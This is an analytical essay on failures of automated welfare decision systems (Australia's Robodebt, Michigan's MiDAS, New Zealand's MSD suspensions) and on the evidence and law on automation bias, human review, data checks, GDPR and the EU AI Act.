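Under Robodebt, DHS asked people about pay from as long as five years earlier, although its own website told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed. DHS wrote to former recipients at addresses that could be years out of date, and it left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. DHS had legal powers to obtain pay details from employers and had used them in the old reviews, but the new process left this work to individuals, who had no such powers.

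Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, Michigan's agency also failed to properly notify the people MiDAS accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. Only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that were appealed were upheld. The share overturned happened to be close to the overall error rate, though appeals are usually a poor guide to it. The agency could have suspended the rule after losing so many appeals.

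### Gains and hidden costs

Michigan had a financial interest in fraud findings. The fund that received penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. David Blanchard, a lawyer for the claimants, called this "balancing the books on the backs of Michigan's poorest and jobless" in a Guardian report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

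The fund's growth overstates the gain from false findings, because the fund also took in penalties for real fraud and began growing before MiDAS. In many of the cases with staff involvement, the agency had never collected the penalty. It owed refunds in only 13 per cent of the staff cases it reversed, about $810 each. By December 2016 the state had also repaid $5.4 million to people it had wrongly found guilty of fraud, but it had not yet reviewed most of the staff cases.

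Australia's apparent gain was largely not real. DHS had overestimated both the number and the average size of the debts, and it had to hire many temporary staff when the online process failed. The refunds and cancelled debts came to about $2.5 billion. But an office acts on the savings it expects, so it can keep a scheme going long after the costs exceed the actual savings. The fourth premise should therefore refer to expected gain. The other half of the premise, that the office does not see the errors, is harder to apply to DHS, which had found them in its own analysis before the scheme began.

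### Officials who had received warnings

This suggests a different explanation for Robodebt, which is that officials knew averaging was unreliable and probably unlawful but went ahead because the government wanted savings. If so, they chose to use a bad rule, and calling that overreliance on a computer makes the choice look like an innocent mistake.

The record supports much of this objection. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the 2015 proposal no longer included averaging. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) announced in March that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Mark Withnell of DHS intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 as they prepared the Cabinet submission, and Serena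 Wilson of DSS intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

Other people were mistaken or misinformed. The DHS staff who first proposed averaging in June 2014 cited a section of the law that allowed it only in particular circumstances, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew then that it was unlawful. According to LSJ, an Australian legal journal, there is also no evidence that DHS received DSS's November 2014 legal advice at the time, although DSS repeatedly raised its concerns in early 2015. Cabinet members who knew nothing of the proposal's history were likely to misunderstand it.

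The two inquiries also lead to different views of Morrison. NACC found that he had not acted corruptly, and Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* reports that NACC attributed his failure to recognise misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, says the finding clears him of the Royal Commission's allegation that he misled Cabinet. But NACC investigated possible corruption in specific events, so its finding does not mean that he, or anyone else it cleared, asked enough questions.

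Automation bias was not the main cause of Robodebt, because senior officials did not adopt income averaging because a computer system recommended it. They still relied too much on the results of averaging, and that is what matters to the person who receives a debt notice. Automation also made their choice much more harmful. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year under the old process, but under the new one the Department of Human Services sent 20,000 letters a week.

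The evidence about motives in Michigan is weaker. Steve Gray, who had exposed the false fraud findings as an advocate and later ran the agency, told Bridge Michigan that the state's low share of jobless people receiving benefits was "baked into the system". That share fell from 40 to 27 per cent by 2019. His remark is evidence that the state made benefits hard to obtain, as it also did by law in 2011, but not that anyone intended to accuse innocent people. The data-import fault suggests that the false findings were a mistake.

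Michigan's response to warnings is easier to criticise. In May 2016 Michigan Public reported that the governor's office said state law prevented it from reviewing cases more than a year old, while Congressman Sander Levin said federal officials disagreed. John Philo of the Sugar Law Center also disputed the state's claim that people were now reviewing every flag. The full review came later. On this evidence, Michigan probably began with a badly designed system and was then slow to repair the harm.

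### New Zealand's suspended benefits

Faults in law, staffing and software can also combine to stop people's payments without anyone intending to withhold money. Since March 2026, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) has been checking the circumstances of about 330,000 clients a year under a new law and suspending payments to those who do not respond in time. *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (MSD, 2026) describes how the ministry also suspended payments to people who had done everything required of them.

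The first fault was in the law, which should have exempted the Winter Energy Payment for pensioners. The omission affected 16,270 people, and a program that applied the law perfectly would still have stopped their payments. The Otago Daily Times' *‘Unacceptable’: Thousands of pensioners miss out on Winter Energy Payment* reports that the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, at first blamed an IT issue, while the social development minister, Louise Upston, blamed a policy omission that had carried over into the law. MSD's review supports Upston's explanation.

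The second was a shortage of staff time. MSD had expected a third of those who responded to report a change in their circumstances, but about 80 per cent did, and fewer people than expected used the online form. Because staff could not process the replies in time, MSD suspended payments to 2,460 people on main benefits and 11,990 receiving supplementary help. Some had their payments restored before the next one was due. The average arrears were $390 for main benefits and $140 for supplementary help.

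An automation fault made the backlog worse by stopping the emails that should have alerted clients to new correspondence. The design of the process also mattered. Otago Daily Times' *Pensioner left distressed after double MSD botch-up* reports that Tom Evison, aged 84, handed in his documents on 21 July, a week before the deadline. MSD had not processed them by 28 July and stopped his disability allowance, in effect treating an unread form as a missing one. He also lost his winter payment because of the gap in the law. More staff would have prevented the first suspension, but so would a rule against stopping payments while a client's reply is waiting to be processed.

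MSD did not know how many people the backlog had affected, because the information was in individual files. The Otago Daily Times reported that Luxon told Parliament he was confident that delays had not led to wrongful cancellations of main benefits, and that Upston answered similar questions there first with "No" and then with "Possibly". MSD later reviewed 51,000 files one by one to find the answer. It identified the affected people itself, restored their payments and paid the arrears, so they did not each have to prove that the system was wrong.

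## What human review, data checks and the law can do

New Zealand's ministry relied on its staff to find the people it had wronged. Many lawmakers place similar trust in people by requiring a person to review what a computer proposes. This review protects claimants only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces.

### What a reviewer has to achieve

Suppose a program decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 per cent of the wrong decisions, or 200, and mistakenly overturns 1 per cent of the 9,500 right ones, or 95. The number of errors falls from 500 to 395. If she overturned 3 per cent of the right decisions, she would add 285 errors and the total would rise to 585. Let $e$ be the program's error rate, $c$ the share of wrong outputs she corrects and $w$ the share of right outputs she overturns. Review reduces errors only if

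$$e\,c > (1-e)\,w.$$

If a program gets 5 per cent of its decisions wrong, a human reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if she is more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. The required ratio rises as the program becomes more accurate.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) model that combined several kinds of input and was right in 75 per cent of trials. They overrode about 39 per cent of the wrong advice but also 28 per cent of the right advice. When a quarter of the advice is wrong, overriding improves accuracy only if people are more than three times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. The participants were about 1.4 times as likely. On average they followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 64 per cent of trials, compared with the 75 per cent they would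 have scored by always following the AI.

### Green's argument

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms, and that most of the evidence contradicts this.

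An office can technically comply with the first kind of rule by having a clerk approve everything. Many of these laws also let people request a human review afterwards, but this helps only those who know of the right and can use it, and it comes after they have been harmed. Discretion doesn't reliably help either. London police who checked matches from a facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores supported release. None of the documents defines "meaningful" input. They typically call for reviewers who can override the algorithm, understand how it works, and consistently weigh all the relevant information. Green finds little evidence that the first two improve decisions, and considers the third very hard to achieve.

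His second objection is that oversight rules make bad systems look safe and move the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. HMRC similarly said that staff had suspended each Child Benefit payment by hand, which was true but did not help the families.

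Green also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, but it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. If a score may never change a sentence, judges have no reason to consider it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that overseeing a system erodes the skills needed to oversee it. A caseworker who has spent three years approving the system's results has had little practice in deciding claims herself, and she needs that practice most in rare, difficult cases.

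### How far the argument reaches

Some of the experiments that found automation bias used people with little reason to be careful. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias had experts doing a task from their own field. This weakens some of the evidence, but the radiologists who accepted planted errors in mammograms were also experts doing their usual work.

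A better reply to Green is that many errors in rule-based decisions concern facts that someone can check, by weighing the child or phoning the claimant. Most of his examples are predictions, and nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend. Green also cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in which staff overrode many of its errors. Most overrides by staff at the US veterans' agency were right too, so people can correct a system when they have information it lacks. A law that requires a reviewer but gives her nothing to check the output against leaves out what made those overrides work.

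Green doesn't want computers to decide alone. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, give evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and wait for public review and approval. Under such a rule, Australian officials would have had to justify income averaging in public. But they left it out of the proposal they sent to Cabinet, and could have left it out of a public justification too. The procedure would therefore need reviewers who can demand the underlying evidence.

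### Deciding before seeing the advice

Green calls one remedy promising: making people form their own view before they see the computer's suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes a test of this with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested the right ingredient in 75 per cent of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait, or ask for the suggestion.

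| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Advice at once | Advice after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing step reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, an effect of about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = .36). People without any AI still did much better on questions where the AI was wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait.

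Total accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so by a rough estimate the forcing step lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. If a program were wrong in only 5 per cent of cases and people reacted in the same way, the forcing step would cause more errors than it prevented. Forcing makes most sense where wrong advice is common, or where following it does far more harm than ignoring good advice.

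### Training and accountability

Telling people to be careful had little effect in a second experiment by Skitka, which used the same flight task. Its 144 students worked alone or in pairs. One third learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and another third learned that they had to. The rest also learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

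Students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who had learned only that they could check. The difference is a third, or about three quarters of a standard deviation. The order to verify, the prompt on the screen and the second person had no significant effect, though the second person also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and a colleague with nothing else to do might have helped more. Neither the training nor any of the other measures reduced the number of events that students missed because the aid failed to announce them.

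The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, report that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used an automated aid checked it more and made fewer errors. But according to the published report on the pilots, making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who are already careful may be more likely to feel accountable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Those whose aid was 60 per cent reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80 per cent reliable, except when they were accountable for their performance. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which reminding users of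 their responsibility did not help, but showing them several ratings of each candidate instead of one overall score did. On this evidence, an office can't expect much from an on-screen reminder that the caseworker is responsible for the decision.

### Showing how reliable the advice is

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result, from a randomised trial with 72 physicians, all trained in the use of AI. The researchers gave them six invented cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the physicians were free to consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained a serious error that the researchers had inserted. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, which the researchers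 had derived from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, but most of the effect probably came from the traffic light. A general accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it can't show users which three recommendations are wrong. The traffic light, like the date on a register entry, helps users see when to doubt the output. As with any second opinion, it can fail if the models that produce the rating make the same mistake as the first model or use the same false record.

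Showing people more information is not enough by itself to help them judge a system's advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants relied appropriately in 61.8 per cent of trials when they saw only the overall advice, and in 66.9 per cent when they also saw separate advice for each kind of input and an explanation. They improved because they followed the AI more often, but they became no better at telling right advice from wrong. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports that several remedies have had no effect on appropriate reliance or made it worse, and that explanations often increase overreliance.

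The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Requiring a written reason only when staff disagree with the computer, as the veterans' agency does, therefore makes agreeing easier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for a reason either way, and making sure that staff who are measured on how many cases they close aren't penalised for overrides.

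It also recommends training with cases known to be wrong and auditing a sample of the decisions in which staff agreed with the system. An office can use planted errors to measure $c$, the share of wrong outputs that its reviewers correct. If they correct 40 of 100, the true share is probably between 30 and 50 per cent. The office can measure $w$ in the same way, using a sample of right outputs. With both figures, it would know whether review reduces errors.

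### Checking the sources and the rules

A reviewer who has only the file can't find an error in it, so someone also has to check the data and the rules. This takes five steps, and the heating supplement is simple enough to illustrate each one.

The city first records who collected each piece of data, for what purpose and period, and whom it leaves out. The note on income would read "tax office, annual earnings divided by twelve". Anyone who compares this with a rule about what a claimant currently has to live on can see the mismatch before the first claim arrives. A similar note on HMRC's travel data would have listed cancelled flights, ferries and the Irish border as possible sources of error.

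Next, the city draws a random sample of decisions and checks them against evidence other than the same records, such as a lease or a home visit. The sample has to include awards as well as refusals. Reviewers should compare each decision with the law as well as with the program's own requirements. The checklist for automated veterans' claims was weak because it covered only the program's requirements. If a sample of $n$ decisions contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below $3/n$ (with 95 per cent confidence), so 300 decisions without an error suggest a rate below 1 per cent. This estimate is for claimants as a whole. If one claimant in 50 lives in a care home, a sample of 300 contains only about six of them, so the city needs a separate sample to learn how the rules treat them.

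The third step is to retest old cases after every change to a rule. The city keeps a file of past claims, runs the old and new versions of the program on all of them, and lists every result that differs. If it raises the income limit from 1,000 to 1,030 euros, only the results of people who live alone on an income between the two figures should change. Any other difference, such as someone on 900 euros losing the supplement, means the change has introduced an error.

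The file of test cases must contain answers that people worked out from the law. If the answers had come from the system itself, Robodebt's averaging rule would have passed every time. Staff also have to repeat the test with newly created cases when codes change. At the Boston hospital, a test case for any two-year-old patient would have exposed the broken lead reminder. But a stored patient with the old code for amiodarone would still have triggered the thyroid reminder, even though it no longer worked for new patients.

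Fourth, the city sets an alarm for changes in how often each rule fires. Suppose a rule fires 400 times a week on average. Chance typically moves the count by about 20, the square root of 400, so the alarm is set to go off when the count is more than 60 above or below the average. If the rule stops firing completely, the alarm goes off in the first week. If the count falls by 1 per cent a week, an alarm that uses the original average will go off after 17 weeks, but one that compares each week with the one before will stay silent. A rule that fires only four times a week needs to be counted over a longer period, because a week without any firings happens by chance about once a year.

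With 200 such rules, chance alone would set off about 28 false alarms a year, and someone would have to look into each. The alarms also miss any fault that leaves the rate unchanged, such as HMRC's longer period of travel data, so they can't replace the random sample.

Finally, the city confirms the facts of a case with a second source before it acts against anyone. HMRC's restored employment check does this for people who have an employer. The claimant is often the easiest second source to consult, but the city should not treat an unanswered letter as an admission of wrongdoing.

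### The American duty to verify

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which amended the Privacy Act, requires US federal agencies to take this last step. The Social Security Administration (1997) requires its staff to independently verify all data from a computer match and give the person advance notice before taking any adverse action based on it.

The Act also requires an agency verifying financial data to confirm the amount of the income or asset, whether the person actually had the use of it, and when. Robodebt's averages would have failed the last requirement, and HMRC's first rollout would have failed the requirements for both verification and notice. Neither scheme was subject to American law, but the comparison shows that American legislators had seen the danger decades earlier.

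The duty to verify data independently has exceptions. An agency's Data Integrity Board, a group of its own senior officials, can waive it for some data when the board has a high degree of confidence that they are accurate. The Privacy Act, as published by the Department of Justice, also excludes matches in which an agency uses only its own records, unless the purpose is to act against federal staff. These internal matches can produce the same mistakes as matches with files from elsewhere, but the agency doesn't have the same duty to verify them.

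### Accuracy and automated decisions in Europe

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Whether data are accurate depends on the purpose for which an organization uses them. The duty applies to whoever uses the data, so the city can't excuse a wrong refusal by pointing out that another office runs the register. It is less clear whether the duty covers the annual income figure, which is true but unsuitable. The city could argue that the figure is accurate, and the claimant could answer that it doesn't accurately show what she lives on now.

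Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It applies whether people wrote the program's rules or the program learned them from examples. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. The last exception matters for benefits because a legislature can authorise automation by statute. Green's objection concerns the word "solely", since a clerk who signs every result might seem to take the decision outside the article. European and British regulators have said that token human involvement does not do so.

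In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the loophole. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts, and a woman whom a lender had refused a loan. The court ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud flags to benefit offices, even if a caseworker signs every refusal. But a court would first need evidence of how heavily caseworkers rely on the flags, and an office can't supply it if it never counts how often they override them.

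### Newer rules in Britain and Australia

The UK has since moved in the other direction. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most significant automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. Organizations must tell people about a decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involved no meaningful human involvement, so much depends on "meaningful", a word that Green found nobody had defined. A family whose benefit stops must still challenge the decision afterwards, with the disadvantages he describes. The Act also leaves in place the criminal courts' presumption that computers work properly.

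From 10 December 2026, Australia will require organizations covered by its Privacy Act to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that significantly affect people. These policies will tell the public that a program exists, but they need not explain how it works. For example, a department could truthfully declare that it uses tax data to assess benefits without mentioning that it averages that data.

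### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can stay aware of this bias, understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it.

Requiring awareness is reasonable, because learning about the two kinds of error was the only measure that helped Skitka's students. But they still followed more than two fifths of the wrong instructions, and their omission errors did not fall. A company could therefore meet this part of Article 14 with good training and still sell a system whose users too readily assume that nothing is wrong when it gives no warning.

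These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Whether the Act covers rules that people wrote

Many of the systems that have caused harm may not come under Article 14, because the Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations" but includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which infer from knowledge that people have encoded. A rule-based system seems to fit both descriptions.

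The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are meant to distinguish AI from simpler software. They count expert systems as AI and give early medical diagnosis programs as an example, so MYCIN would qualify. They exclude basic data processing, which follows fixed human-written rules without machine learning or logical inference, such as a database search for every customer who bought a product last month.

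The distinction is hard to apply. The guidelines list sorting, searching, matching and chaining among the operations with which an AI system can reason, but they exclude databases that sort and filter from the definition. They treat expert systems for diagnosis as AI in one paragraph and refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" in another. Each claimant would get the same answer whether the city ran its three heating rules through an inference procedure that chains them together or a clerk put them into a spreadsheet formula, but the first looks like AI and the second looks like basic data processing.

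Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticised an earlier draft for having "replicated and magnified" the contradictions in recital 12, which remain in the final text. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties also accuses the Commission of contradicting the recital. It notes that the Act's high-risk areas include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, so the classification has consequences for a benefit office.

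Some exclusion is sensible, because without one the Act could cover every payroll spreadsheet in Europe. But Robodebt's rule was a division followed by a benefit formula, which is closer to a spreadsheet than to MYCIN, so the Act probably would not have covered it. A system's technique is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A test based on what the system decides, and about whom, would fit past failures better.

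The European Commission's guidelines on what counts as an AI system under the AI Act are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. The guidelines say that the definition should not be applied mechanically and that no complete list of the systems it covers is possible. Until the court rules, a benefit office whose program follows written rules can plausibly argue that the AI Act does not apply to it. It can't avoid the GDPR this way, because the GDPR's duties on accuracy and automated decisions don't depend on whether a program counts as AI.
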